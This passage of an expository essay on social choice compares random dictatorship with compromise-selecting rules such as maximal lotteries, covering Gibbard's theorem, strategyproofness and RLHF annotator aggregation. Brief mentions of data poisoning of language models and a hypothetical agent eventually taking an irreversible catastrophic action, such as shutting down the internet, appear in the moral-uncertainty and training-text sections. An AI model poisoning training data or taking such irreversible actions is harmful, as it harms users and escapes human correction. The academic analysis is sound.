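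That is the best case for saying that nothing is lost, but it depends on treating a second choice as no better than a last choice. Someone who objects to the rule because it ignores second choices is unlikely to accept a measure that ignores them too. The unfairness in the example also comes from the same people losing every time, which happens to nobody under the points system. Repetition doesn't change the earlier comparison, because n decisions are worth n/k to each person under the draw and nt under the compromise. A person who also values having their own view prevail now and then could add that to the value of the draw, but this would only raise the threshold for t, not remove it.

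Random draws don't reliably give each camp its share of decisions. The aesthetes have about a 32% chance of winning none of their four decisions. Saunders accepts that proportional outcomes might be the ideal, and proportional chances the best approximation when those outcomes can't be achieved. When the same question keeps coming up, the camps could take turns deciding it.

His defence of the lottery is also limited in scope. He intends it for societies in which a persistent minority knows it will lose every vote, and he thinks it suits conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible. He adds that it is easier to justify when the stakes are small and people trust each other, as when friends choose a restaurant. The stakes are far higher when deciding who gets the last ventilator.

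Another of his arguments is harder to answer by pointing to second choices. A small group may be right about something, and if it wins a draw and tries its policy, others may see the results and defer to it later. A hospital that always used the points system would not find out how well a pure lottery between patients works.

### Bland and unprincipled compromises

A middle position can also be a bad option. Saunders gives the example of a public project that needs a large budget. People might reasonably want to spend either a lot or nothing, because half the money would buy something useless. In such cases, he suggests, each side may prefer some chance of getting everything it wants over a compromise that is little better than nothing. He regards the lottery as its own kind of compromise, offering "proportionate chances rather than proportionate results".

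If both sides think half the budget is worse than either alternative, it is not a compromise option as defined here, because nobody prefers it to the other side's favourite. If they think it is only slightly better than the other side's favourite, it is a compromise option, but its t is close to 0 and, by the threshold, the draw is already better. Saunders's point is therefore a good reason not to choose every available compromise, but it does not justify a rule that gives even the best ones no chance.

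When the options are moral positions, a bland one such as "weigh all the relevant factors" might be everyone's second choice simply because it commits nobody to anything. Once somebody specifies how many points the hospital will give for survival odds and for youth, the camps may disagree about the points system too. M counts as a compromise only if it is still everyone's second choice when the details are filled in.

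Others object that a mixed policy follows from no principle. Wendt (2024) argues that the moral limits on compromise are the same as those on any other action. A compromise that involves killing, lying or stealing can be impermissible for that reason, and not because it is a compromise. Two historical cases in May's *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy* (2005) fit this view. The American compromises of 1820 and 1850 were unacceptable because they permitted slavery. The agreement before South Africa's 1994 election, which promised cabinet posts to every party with more than 10% of the vote, involved concessions but violated no fundamental democratic principle.

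On this view, the objection applies to particular options, whichever rule selects them. If one side's favourite is a grave injustice, random dictatorship still adopts it with a probability equal to that side's weight.

### Halfway between a true view and a false one

May's main argument is about moral truth. He distinguishes correction, in which people come to think their earlier position was wrong, from compromise, in which disagreement leads them to accept a position they still think is worse. He imagines a politician, Jane, whose position really is the best one, so moving towards her opponents would make the policy worse. May grants that a compromise sometimes turns out to be the best balance of the values involved, but says that Jane should then change her mind and hold that position on its merits. In his view, disagreement alone gives her no principled reason to compromise, only pragmatic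 ones, such as the risk of otherwise achieving nothing.

In the ventilator case, this argument is uncomfortable for supporters of M, the points system. Nobody ranks M first, so nobody in the group believes it is the right policy. If S is right, M is certainly wrong, whereas the draw has a one in three chance of selecting the right policy.

A small mistake can still be better than a one in three chance of avoiding a large one. Suppose the right policy is worth 1, the two wrong favourites are worth 0, and M is worth t because it is partly right. The draw is then worth one third, so M is better if t is greater than one third, as before. But t now measures closeness to the moral truth, not the satisfaction of a camp. The draw is better if only the exact truth has any value, since t is then 0, but few people think that about ventilators, where a policy can save more or fewer lives and treat patients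 more or less fairly. The draw's chance of selecting the right policy is also only the share of people who already favour it.

May's argument does not favour the lottery over the compromise, either. If Jane is sure that S is right, she has no principled reason to accept a lottery that usually selects something else. She may have a pragmatic reason to accept M, if it gives her more of what she cares about than a one-in-three chance of S would.

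Philosophers have disputed his claim that reasons for compromising are only ever pragmatic. *On the possibility of principled moral compromise* (2013) argues that compromising can show respect for people we have reason to regard as our equals in judgement, and can acknowledge our limits as moral reasoners. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* argues that when people disagree about policy, principled reasons for compromising can help make a position the best one all things considered. Even if these replies succeed, they explain why Jane should be willing to accept less than she thinks is right, but not what she should accept instead. Respect for her opponents could lead her to the points system or to giving each of them an equal chance of deciding.

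### Moral theories as voters

The same question arises when a single person or machine is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories replace the camps, and the degree of belief in each theory, called its credence, replaces the camp's weight. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested several ways of combining theories by training small programs in a simulated trolley problem on a grid.

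In the version that matters here, a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The agent can push a large man onto the tracks, which stops the trolley but harms him, flip a switch that sends the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who comes to harm. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and gives pushing the man a much heavier penalty than flipping the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman used these scores:

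| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is more than 2, flipping the switch is a compromise option because it is second best by both theories. To measure how good a compromise it is, we can rescale each theory's scores so that its best action is worth 1 and its worst 0. For X = 10, flipping the switch is then worth 8/9 by the utilitarian scores and 3/4 by the deontological ones. With equal credences, a random dictatorship between the theories would be worth only 1/2 by either.

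Ecoffet and Lehman first tried a method called Nash voting. Each theory had its own learning program with an equal budget of votes, which it could cast for or against any action. The votes counted in proportion to the theory's credence, and the agent took the action with the highest total. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never flipped the switch. It pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence, even when the lead was narrow. They named this flaw "No Compromise".

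Nash voting involves no lottery, so the compromise loses for a different reason than it does in a random dictatorship. Each program could predict what its opponent would do, and it did best by spending its whole budget on its own favourite. When Ecoffet and Lehman varied the opponent during training, so that a program had no information about which theory it faced, the agent did sometimes flip the switch.

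Their second method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by using each theory's actual scores. It rescales them to the same average and spread, then adds them up, weighted by credence. A simplified calculation for a single decision, with X = 10 and equal credences, gives about 0.49 for flipping the switch, −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing. In the experiments, the agent flipped the switch whenever the credences were fairly similar, and did so over a wider range of credences as X increased. A weakness of the method is that adding a disastrous action that neither theory would ever recommend could change the agent's choice among the other actions.

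In an appendix, Ecoffet and Lehman point out that random dictatorship, which they did not run, has the same "No Compromise" flaw. In their example, three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory, and 100, 99 and 0 under the other. With equal credences, the draw has an expected score of 50 under each theory, while the middle action scores 99 under both but is never chosen.

Ecoffet and Lehman also raise an objection to the repeated draws that are supposed to give every view its share. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% recommends an action that is catastrophic according to the other theories, such as shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at every step, it will almost certainly take that action eventually, and the action can't be undone. Saunders's answer to a similar worry about extremist minorities is to keep unjust policies off the ballot, which requires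 somebody to decide beforehand what counts as unjust. Ecoffet and Lehman consider drawing only once, before the agent goes into use, but doubt that this would work in practice. Many teams would deploy agents, each with a separate draw, and designers would have to draw again every time they revised the credences.

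## What must be given up to let the compromise win?

A rule that takes account of more than first choices gives people a new way to influence the result, which is to misreport their second choices. A member of the survival camp who ranks the points system second could put it last to make it less likely to win. Random dictatorship never rewards this. Her ballot matters only if the draw picks her, and she then gets whatever she put first, so she should name her true favourite.

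### Gibbard's theorem

Strategyproofness is a demanding condition for a rule that uses chance. A person must never be able to raise her expected utility by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report and whichever utilities fit her true ranking.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never choose a Pareto-dominated option, meaning one that everyone ranks below the same alternative. The theorem assumes that there are at least three options and that people may rank them in any order without ties.

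In the ventilator case, no option Pareto-dominates the points system, M, because each camp prefers only its own favourite to M and the favourites differ. Giving M a chance there does no harm in itself. But a strategyproof rule that gives M a chance in this case will choose a dominated option for some other set of rankings.

The theorem follows from a more general result by Gibbard, which Brandt and colleagues restate in their paper on relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency. Every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simpler strategyproof rules, each of which either uses only one person's ranking or only ever chooses between two fixed options. If such a lottery never chooses a dominated option, it can't include a rule that only chooses between two options, such as S and Y, because that rule would pick one of them even if everyone preferred L to both. It also can't include a rule that uses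 one person's ranking but sometimes picks something other than her favourite, because that pick would be dominated if everyone shared her ranking. This leaves only rules that pick one person's favourite, and a lottery over those is a random dictatorship.

### Why people can gain by hiding a Condorcet winner

M is the Condorcet winner in the ventilator case, so a natural alternative is a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. No such rule is strategyproof. Brandt and colleagues prove this with three voters and three options, and their example matches the ventilator case without M. Take one person from each camp:

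- The survival member ranks S > Y > L.
- The youth member ranks Y > L > S.
- The draw member ranks L > S > Y.

These rankings form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, but the rule must still give at least one policy, say S, a positive probability.

If the survival member's true ranking is instead S > L > Y, then L is the Condorcet winner, because the youth and draw members prefer it to S, and the survival and draw members prefer it to Y. If everyone reports honestly, the rule elects L for certain. But if the survival member reports S > Y > L, she recreates the cycle and gets some chance of S, so she benefits from lying if S matters enough to her.

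If the rule gives S no chance in the cycle, it must give Y or L some chance. The same argument then applies to the youth member or the draw member, because all three have symmetric positions in the cycle.

### Strategyproof rules that give the compromise a chance

A strategyproof rule can still give a Condorcet winner some chance of winning. Brandt and colleagues show that, with at least three voters and m options, the highest probability such a rule can guarantee is 2/m. The randomized Copeland rule achieves this by drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Nobody has a reason to lie, because the ballots don't affect which pair is drawn, and voting for the option you like less never helps when there are only two. A Condorcet winner wins whenever it is in the pair, which happens with probability 2/m.

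The randomized Borda rule also draws two options at random, but then lets one randomly drawn person choose between them. Each option's probability is proportional to its Borda score, the points it would get under the Borda rule. With one person per camp, M gets two points from each, or six in total, while S, Y and L get four each, so M's probability is 6/18. Under randomized Copeland, M wins three of the six possible pairwise votes, and the other policies win one each.

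| Rule | S | Y | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Randomized Borda | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Randomized Copeland | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Randomized Copeland and randomized Borda give up the guarantee that a unanimous favourite wins. Suppose everyone ranks S > M > Y > L. Random dictatorship always selects S. Randomized Copeland and randomized Borda both select S with probability only 1/2, M with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 1/6, although everyone prefers S to both M and Y. With ten options, a unanimous favourite would win only one time in five under either rule.

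Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least four options and five voters, a strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of α must sometimes give a dominated option at least

α(m − 2)/(m − 1).

For four options and α = 1/2, this is 1/3, the chance M gets in the unanimous example. A group can reduce a dominated option's chance of winning by accepting a smaller guarantee for the compromise. For example, using randomized Copeland one time in ten and random dictatorship otherwise would give M a 5% chance in the ventilator case and never give a dominated option more than about 3.3%. Mixtures of these two rules are the only rules that treat all voters alike and keep the maximum chance of a dominated option as low as possible for a given guarantee.

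A group that will accept only a very small chance of choosing a dominated option ends up close to random dictatorship. By another theorem, if a strategyproof rule for four options never gives a dominated option more than a 1% chance, it must be a mixture in which random dictatorship has a weight of at least 96%. Such a rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner at most a 1.5% chance.

### Weaker protection against lying

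These results depend on a strict definition, under which a rule fails if even one person with unusual utilities could gain by lying. Suppose the group in the full ventilator case, again with one person per camp, uses the Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks among all the options with equal probability. If everyone votes honestly, M wins. If the survival member instead ranks M last, M loses to both Y and L, there is no Condorcet winner, and each policy has a 1/4 chance of being chosen.

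Let S be worth 1 to her, M worth t, Y worth s and L worth 0. Lying gives her an expected value of (1 + t + s)/4, which is more than t only if t is less than (1 + s)/3. So she gains by lying only if she values the compromise, M, so little that she would prefer random dictatorship to it in the first place.

*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) studies a weaker definition, which counts a lie as successful only if it raises the person's expected utility under every set of utilities that fits their ranking. The survival member's lie therefore doesn't count. The Condorcet rule passes this test, and so does any rule that draws options in proportion to a power of the number of pairwise votes they win. M wins three and the other policies one each, so squaring these numbers gives M a probability of 9/12, and cubing them gives it 27/30. For any positive limit,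 however small, some rule passes the test, always elects the Condorcet winner and keeps the probability of dominated options within that limit.

The drawback of the weaker test is that it doesn't count a lie that would benefit nearly everyone with a given ranking if a few people with that ranking wouldn't benefit.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies an intermediate requirement that protects only against lies by people whose utilities belong to a chosen set. With three options, the Condorcet rule is safe if everyone values their second choice halfway between their first and last. Swapping a certain second choice for an even draw then gains nothing, because both are worth 1/2. With four evenly spaced options, however, someone facing her third choice, worth 1/3, would prefer an even draw, which is still worth 1/2. Lederer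 proves that with four or more options, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is safe, even if everyone's utilities are spaced in the same fixed way, so that a ranking determines them.

### When the preferences have a known shape

Gibbard's theorem also assumes that people might rank the options in any order. A group that knows more about its members' preferences can do better.

The ventilator policies form a star with M at the centre, and all three camps have single-peaked preferences on it. Anyone with such preferences ranks M first or second. Chatterji and colleagues describe a simple rule for stars: if everyone has the same favourite, adopt it, and otherwise adopt the centre. In the ventilator case, the rule selects M for certain. Nobody can gain by lying, because a lie can avoid M only if everyone else names the same favourite and the liar names it too, and a liar with single-peaked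 preferences likes that option less than M. The rule also never chooses a dominated option.

Like random dictatorship, this rule uses only first choices. But when two people name different favourites, the rule can also rely on the star, which ensures that M is nobody's third or fourth choice.

The rule fails if that inference is wrong. Suppose someone ranks S > Y > L > M and everyone else wants Y. If she names S, she gets M, her last choice, so she should pretend to want Y.

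On a line of four or more options, the group needs chance as well. Suppose two people are choosing between no limit on embryo research, a 28-day limit, a 14-day limit and a ban. If one wants no limit and the other a 14-day limit, the only compromise is 28 days. If one wants 28 days and the other a ban, the only compromise is 14 days. Now suppose the first person wants 28 days and the second wants 14. The first could get 28 days by claiming to want no limit, and the second could get 14 days by claiming to want a ban. A rule without chance can give only one of them their first choice, so the other has a reason to exaggerate.

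Chatterji and colleagues solve this by drawing an option with fixed probabilities. The group adopts the drawn option if it lies between the two favourites, and otherwise adopts the nearer favourite. The first person would then gain nothing by claiming to want no limit, because the claim would only replace the 28-day limit with no limit whenever no limit was drawn.

They extend this rule to branching shapes and any number of people, and also prove a converse. The weak compromise property requires a rule to give at least one compromise a chance whenever one exists. If a strategyproof rule has this property, looks only at first choices and always adopts a unanimous favourite, then people's preferences must be single-peaked on a line or a branching shape. The proof assumes that the possible rankings are fairly varied. A chain of options must connect any two options, and for each pair of neighbours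 in the chain, two of the possible rankings must be identical except that those neighbours swap first and second place.

The result also depends on the other conditions. Randomized Copeland gives M a chance of winning whatever shape the preferences have, but it uses more than voters' first choices and does not always select a unanimous favourite.

A different kind of restriction applies to the group as a whole. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) considers groups with an odd number of voters whose combined ballots always produce a Condorcet winner. Electing that winner is then strategyproof. Anyone who prefers an option y to the Condorcet winner x already ranks y above x, so lying can't increase y's support against x. The lies described earlier all worked by producing sets of ballots without a Condorcet winner, which this restriction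 excludes. There is good evidence that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner, but a group can hardly forbid sets of ballots that lack one.

### Authors were not voting

Strategyproofness justifies excluding compromises only if people might otherwise lie about their views. Most of the people who wrote a language model's training text had no strategic reason to lie. They were writing for readers, often years before anyone trained a model on their words, and no rule a developer applied later could change what they had already written. If a model does behave like a random dictatorship over the people who wrote its training text, it never selects compromises, and the strategyproofness it gains has very little benefit.

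Some people publish text to influence models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alber and colleagues on how vulnerable medical language models are to such data poisoning. Random dictatorship offers little protection against this, because it removes the incentive to misstate a favourite but not the incentive to publish more. Wojtowicz and colleagues state that honesty is the best policy only if a person's weight doesn't depend on what that person reports. In training text, a camp's weight grows with how much it publishes. If the survival camp wrote three times as much as each of the other camps, its weight would rise from 1/3 to 3/5, and so would the probability of S. Majority rules are also vulnerable, since S would then beat M by 60 to 40.

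### Annotators have more reason to lie

The people developers pay to compare a model's answers are much more like voters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use their comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) warns that workers may misreport their preferences to gain influence or pay.

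*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in a simplified setting, RLHF selects the option with the highest Borda score. Unlike the randomized Borda rule, this method involves no chance and is not strategyproof. Suppose the annotators are the two original embryo camps, with 55% favouring no limit and 45% a ban. The average scores are 1.1 for no limit, 1.0 for the 14-day limit and 0.9 for the ban, so no limit wins. If the smaller camp pretends that the 14-day limit is its first choice and the ban its second, the 14-day limit's score rises to 1.45 and it wins. But if the larger camp responds by pretending to rank the 14-day limit last, that score falls to 0.9 and no limit wins again.

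*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests, as a less manipulable alternative, rules that always elect the Condorcet winner. In this example, such a rule resists the smaller camp's lie, because having no limit still beats the 14-day limit by 55 to 45. The three-person proof shows that it would not resist every lie.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study a method that estimates what each annotator values and then looks for the policy with the highest total welfare. They show that a single annotator can badly distort the result. In their worst case, one annotator strongly disagrees with the others and claims to care intensely about a feature of the answers that in fact matters to nobody. The model then ends up with a policy that has almost no value to the group, although a very good one was available.

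They also show that any fully strategyproof RLHF method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case.

Their own method estimates how much each annotator wants each feature of an answer, then uses the median estimate for that feature. Someone above the median can't move it by exaggerating. Because the estimates are uncertain, a small incentive to lie remains, but the bound on it halves when each annotator provides four times as many comparisons. The method assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently.

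The median can select a compromise. Suppose a ventilator policy can have any of three features, which are considering survival odds, considering age, and using a draw. Three annotators each want a different pair of these features, object to the third, and care equally about all three features. Two of the three annotators want each feature, so the median policy includes them all, much like the points system. Nobody ranks this policy first, but it is a compromise option because each annotator agrees with it on two features and with any other annotator's favourite on only one.

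Wojtowicz and colleagues are more positive about ordinary RLHF. They assume that annotators always pick the answer they prefer, and that the model faces the same mix of two-way choices in use as in training. The trained model then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that settles each choice by drawing an annotator. Such a lottery is strategyproof, and it is a random dictatorship if each annotator's weight is the same on every question. The two papers disagree because they model the final step differently. Exaggerated preferences can change the result if training looks for the single best policy, but not if the model continues to choose by chance, because each annotator's vote on a question then counts the same however strongly she claims to feel.

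Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much welfare random dictatorship loses in practice. In theory it can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare, but it lost only a limited fraction with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in how strongly they felt than in what they wanted.

As Kim and colleagues point out, a developer who wanted a random dictatorship over more than two options would need more than pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the annotators rank no limit > 14-day limit > ban, and the other half rank the three in reverse. Every pairwise vote is a tie. The same is true if half rank 14-day limit > no limit > ban and the other half rank those in reverse. The comparisons are identical in both cases, even though the 14-day limit is nobody's first choice in the first case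 and half the annotators' first choice in the second.

All of these methods assume that annotators have preferences to report or conceal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that their responses often reflect no genuine preference. If an annotator has no settled view on embryo research and clicks on whichever answer reads better, she isn't lying, so a strategyproof rule would not make her response more informative.

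## How do maximal lotteries pick a compromise?

A group that gives up strict strategyproofness can use maximal lotteries, which select the points system, M, with certainty. They also give an answer when there is no Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries use pairwise votes, so ranking an option second counts in its favour against everything ranked third or lower.

### A game between two players

The majority margin of one option over another is

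m(x, y) = the share of people who prefer x to y − the share who prefer y to x.

If 60% of a group prefers x to y, the margin of x over y is 0.2 and the margin of y over x is −0.2.

Now imagine two players who each name an option without knowing what the other will name. The second player pays the first the margin of her option over his, or collects from her if that margin is negative. This is a zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains the other loses. Either player may also choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If the first player draws her option from a lottery p and the second draws his from a lottery q, her average payoff is

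Σ p(x) q(y) m(x, y), summed over all pairs of options.

A maximal lottery is a lottery p for which this sum is at least 0 for every q. It is a strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. To check that a lottery is maximal, we only need to test it against each single option, because its payoff against a mixture is an average of its payoffs against the options in that mixture.

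People submit rankings, a computer solves the game to find the lottery, and the group draws one option from it. Because the lottery solves the game, it has a useful property. If one option is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, a randomly chosen voter is at least as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* therefore describes a maximal lottery as a randomised analogue of a Condorcet winner.

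A maximal lottery always exists, even when there is no Condorcet winner. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a value v, such that one player can guarantee herself at least v on average and the other can prevent her from averaging more than v. In this game both players have the same choices and face the same payoffs, so neither has an advantage and v must be 0. A strategy that guarantees at least 0 on average is a maximal lottery. Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, finds one quickly.

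There is exactly one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and nobody's ranking has ties. With an even number, there can be several. For example, if half the group ranks the options in the reverse order of the other half, every margin is 0 and every lottery is maximal. Such cases are rare, and an arbitrarily small change in the size of the camps can leave only one maximal lottery.

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965. Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984, studied them in more detail and named them. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have all rediscovered them since.

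### Two Condorcet winners and a cycle

In the ventilator case, M beats each of the other policies by two to one, a margin of 1/3. A lottery that gives S, Y and L a total probability of r loses by r/3 on average against an opponent who always names M, so it can be maximal only if r is 0. The only maximal lottery therefore gives M a probability of 1.

The same argument works for any Condorcet winner, however small its margins. In the embryo example where 49% most want no limit, 2% the 14-day limit and 49% a ban, the 14-day limit beats each rival by 51 to 49. Its margin is only 0.02, but it gets a probability of 1, whereas random dictatorship gives it 2%. (With only two camps of unequal size, the larger camp's favourite is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery passes over the compromise too.)

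Chance comes in when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 0.1, B beats D by 0.2, and D beats A by 0.3. A group has these margins if, for example,

- 35% rank A > B > D,
- 25% rank B > D > A,
- 20% rank D > A > B, and
- 20% rank D > B > A.

A player who always named the same option would lose to an opponent who noticed. A lottery that breaks even against all three options is safe, so let a, b and d be the probabilities of A, B and D, and set each average payoff to 0:

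- Against A: 0.3d − 0.1b = 0, so b = 3d.
- Against B: 0.1a − 0.2d = 0, so a = 2d.
- Against D: 0.2b − 0.3a = 0, which holds because 0.2 × 3d = 0.3 × 2d.

The probabilities add up to 1, so 6d = 1. The maximal lottery gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and D 1/6.

D gets the smallest probability even though its victory over A is the largest. Because D beats A so heavily, a small chance of D is enough to offset B's loss to A. D also has the most first choices, so random dictatorship would give it 40%, with 35% for A and 25% for B. Borda scores don't explain the result either, since B and D have equal scores.

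The two rules can also agree. If the hospital drops M from its list, S, Y and L form a cycle with equal margins, and both rules give each policy a one-third chance.

How much the rule relies on chance in practice depends on how common cycles are. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that a summary of 37 empirical studies found that cycles are possible but probably not widespread. In simulations with 15 voters whose preferences reflect positions in a political space, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. Even without a Condorcet winner, the lottery tends to include few options. Across several models of opinion with up to 30 options, it gave a positive probability to fewer than four on average. Most of the empirical evidence comes from elections, though, and nobody has shown that cycles are as rare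 in disagreements about moral principles.

### The conditions that single out the rule

One reason to use maximal lotteries is that they elect Condorcet winners, but many other rules do too. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that only maximal lotteries satisfy two other conditions, given mild technical requirements, such as the rule nearly always returning a single lottery.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, the combined group can choose it too. Random dictatorship satisfies this condition because the combined probabilities are weighted averages of the two groups' probabilities. Maximal lotteries satisfy it because the margins average in the same way. If a lottery p never loses under either group's margins, it can't lose under a weighted average of them.

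Without chance, this condition conflicts with electing Condorcet winners. Suppose three people at one hospital are choosing between S, Y and L. Two rank S > L > Y and one ranks L > Y > S, so S is the Condorcet winner. At a second hospital, six people split evenly among the three ventilator camps. Their preferences form a perfect cycle, so a fair rule without chance has to declare a three-way tie. If the hospitals merge, L beats both S and Y by five votes to four, so L becomes the Condorcet winner even though S was acceptable at both hospitals.

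The maximal lottery for the merged group also selects L, but this doesn't violate the condition, because the two hospitals never agreed on a lottery. The second hospital's only maximal lottery is an even draw between the three policies, which the first hospital didn't choose. One could fairly object that the switch from S to L is still odd, and that the condition doesn't cover it.

Composition-consistency requires similar versions of an option to divide its probability as they would in a vote on those versions alone. Random dictatorship fails this requirement for the two versions of S, because it gives S1 the whole third although only the survival camp prefers S1 to S2. Without M on the list, the maximal lottery gives that third to S2, because between two options it selects the one the majority prefers. The survival camp may resent this, since the other camps have chosen which version of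 its policy gets a chance.

Random dictatorship does satisfy cloning-consistency, which is weaker than composition-consistency. But maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both cloning-consistency and population-consistency and always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig see this theorem as one way to settle the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because population-consistency is closely associated with the Borda rule.

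Their proof starts with two options, where the conditions already force majority rule. They then suppose that some rule satisfies the conditions but returns a lottery that isn't maximal. From this they show that, across a whole region of possible opinion, the rule returns both a Condorcet winner with certainty and an even lottery over several options. That contradicts the requirement that a rule nearly always return a single lottery.

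The comparison with random dictatorship extends to some other properties, several of which Brandt sets side by side in his survey:

| Property | Random dictatorship | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Population-consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning-consistency | Yes | Yes |
| Composition-consistency | No | Yes |
| Always elects a Condorcet winner | No | Yes |
| Never chooses a Pareto-dominated option | Yes | Yes |
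| Always passes the regret test | No | Yes |
| Adding an option never raises another's probability | Yes | No |
| Strategyproof | Yes | No |

Random dictatorship fails the regret test in the ventilator case, because every camp is more likely to prefer M to the drawn policy than the reverse. Under a maximal lottery, nobody does worse on this test by voting, although voting can still lower a person's expected utility. Under random dictatorship, voting always helps a person unless she was already sure of getting her favourite.

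Random dictatorship handles changes to the list of options better than maximal lotteries. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that adding a third option can raise the probability of a losing option from 0 to 1/3 under maximal lotteries. In the ventilator example, if the list contains only S and Y, S wins by two to one and Y gets probability 0. Adding L creates the cycle and raises Y to 1/3. Adding M as well reduces all three to 0. Under random dictatorship, a new option can only take probability from the others, because each person either keeps their old favourite or moves to the new one. Random dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies a strong version of this property, never chooses a dominated option and meets a further independence condition, so each rule has its own axioms in its favour.

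The lie that works against other rules that elect M also works against maximal lotteries. If each ventilator camp has one person, the member of the survival camp can rank M last, which turns the lottery into an even draw between S, Y and L. As under the Condorcet rule, she gains only if she prefers random dictatorship to M.

### Other rules that always elect a Condorcet winner

The simplest alternative is the Condorcet rule, which gives every option an equal chance when there is no Condorcet winner. Potthoff suggested it for three options in 1970. Lederer shows that with three options and an odd number of voters, it is the only rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and under which people who value their second choice exactly halfway between the other two can't gain by lying.

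Another approach is to change the payoffs in the game. Kreweras's version counts only which option wins each pairwise vote, not by how much, so it gives A, B and D one third each in the cycle above. Cubing the margins instead gives larger margins more relative weight. The margins become 0.001, 0.008 and 0.027, and the lottery gives A 22%, B 75% and D 3%. The cubed version satisfies composition-consistency but fails population-consistency when there are four or more options.

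A group could also choose uniformly at random from the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of that set.

All these rules select M with certainty in the ventilator case and the 14-day limit in the 49/2/49 case. Someone who only wants to stop a lottery from ignoring compromises therefore has little reason to prefer one rule over another, except for how they handle cycles.

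### When 98% would rather have the draw

The 49/2/49 case is also the setting for a serious objection to electing Condorcet winners at all. Suppose members of both large camps value their favourite at 1, the other camp's favourite at 0, and the 14-day limit at only 0.2. Random dictatorship is worth

0.49 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.494

to each of them, more than twice as much as the limit. So 98% of the group would prefer the draw, and the maximal lottery gives them the limit anyway.

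This can happen because the game compares options after the draw, not before it. Someone who wants no limit gets an outcome she prefers to the 14-day limit in 49% of draws and one she likes less in another 49%, so she counts equally for and against the limit, as does someone who wants a ban. The large camps therefore cancel out, and the 2% who most want the limit decide the result. The calculation leaves out the size of gains and losses, even though the large camps have much more to gain from a good draw than to lose from a bad one.

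Part of the answer is that rankings don't show how much people value the compromise either. The same rankings fit a group in which the large camps value the limit at 0.9, and everyone in that group would do much worse under the draw than under the limit. A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two groups alike, so it will serve one of them badly. The maximal lottery does this to the group that dislikes the compromise, while random dictatorship does it to the group that likes it.

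The loss is also bounded if people and options are points in a space and people want an outcome close to their own position. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* reports that the average distance under a maximal lottery is then at most three times the lowest possible. If the two large camps are 1 apart and each is 0.8 from the limit, choosing the limit gives an average distance of 0.784, about one and a half times the 0.506 that either large camp's favourite would give. But random dictatorship has a guarantee at least as good, so this reply shows only that the loss is bounded.

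### Letting lotteries stand as candidates

A more ambitious reply is to ask people how much they value each option and then let them vote on lotteries. Garrabrant develops this idea in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, beginning with *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022). Every lottery over the options becomes a candidate, alongside the options themselves. In a vote between two lotteries, each person supports the one that gives them the higher expected utility. The two players in the game now name lotteries, and an optimal mixed strategy is a lottery over lotteries, which Garrabrant calls a maximal lottery-lottery. The group draws a lottery from it and then draws an option from that lottery.

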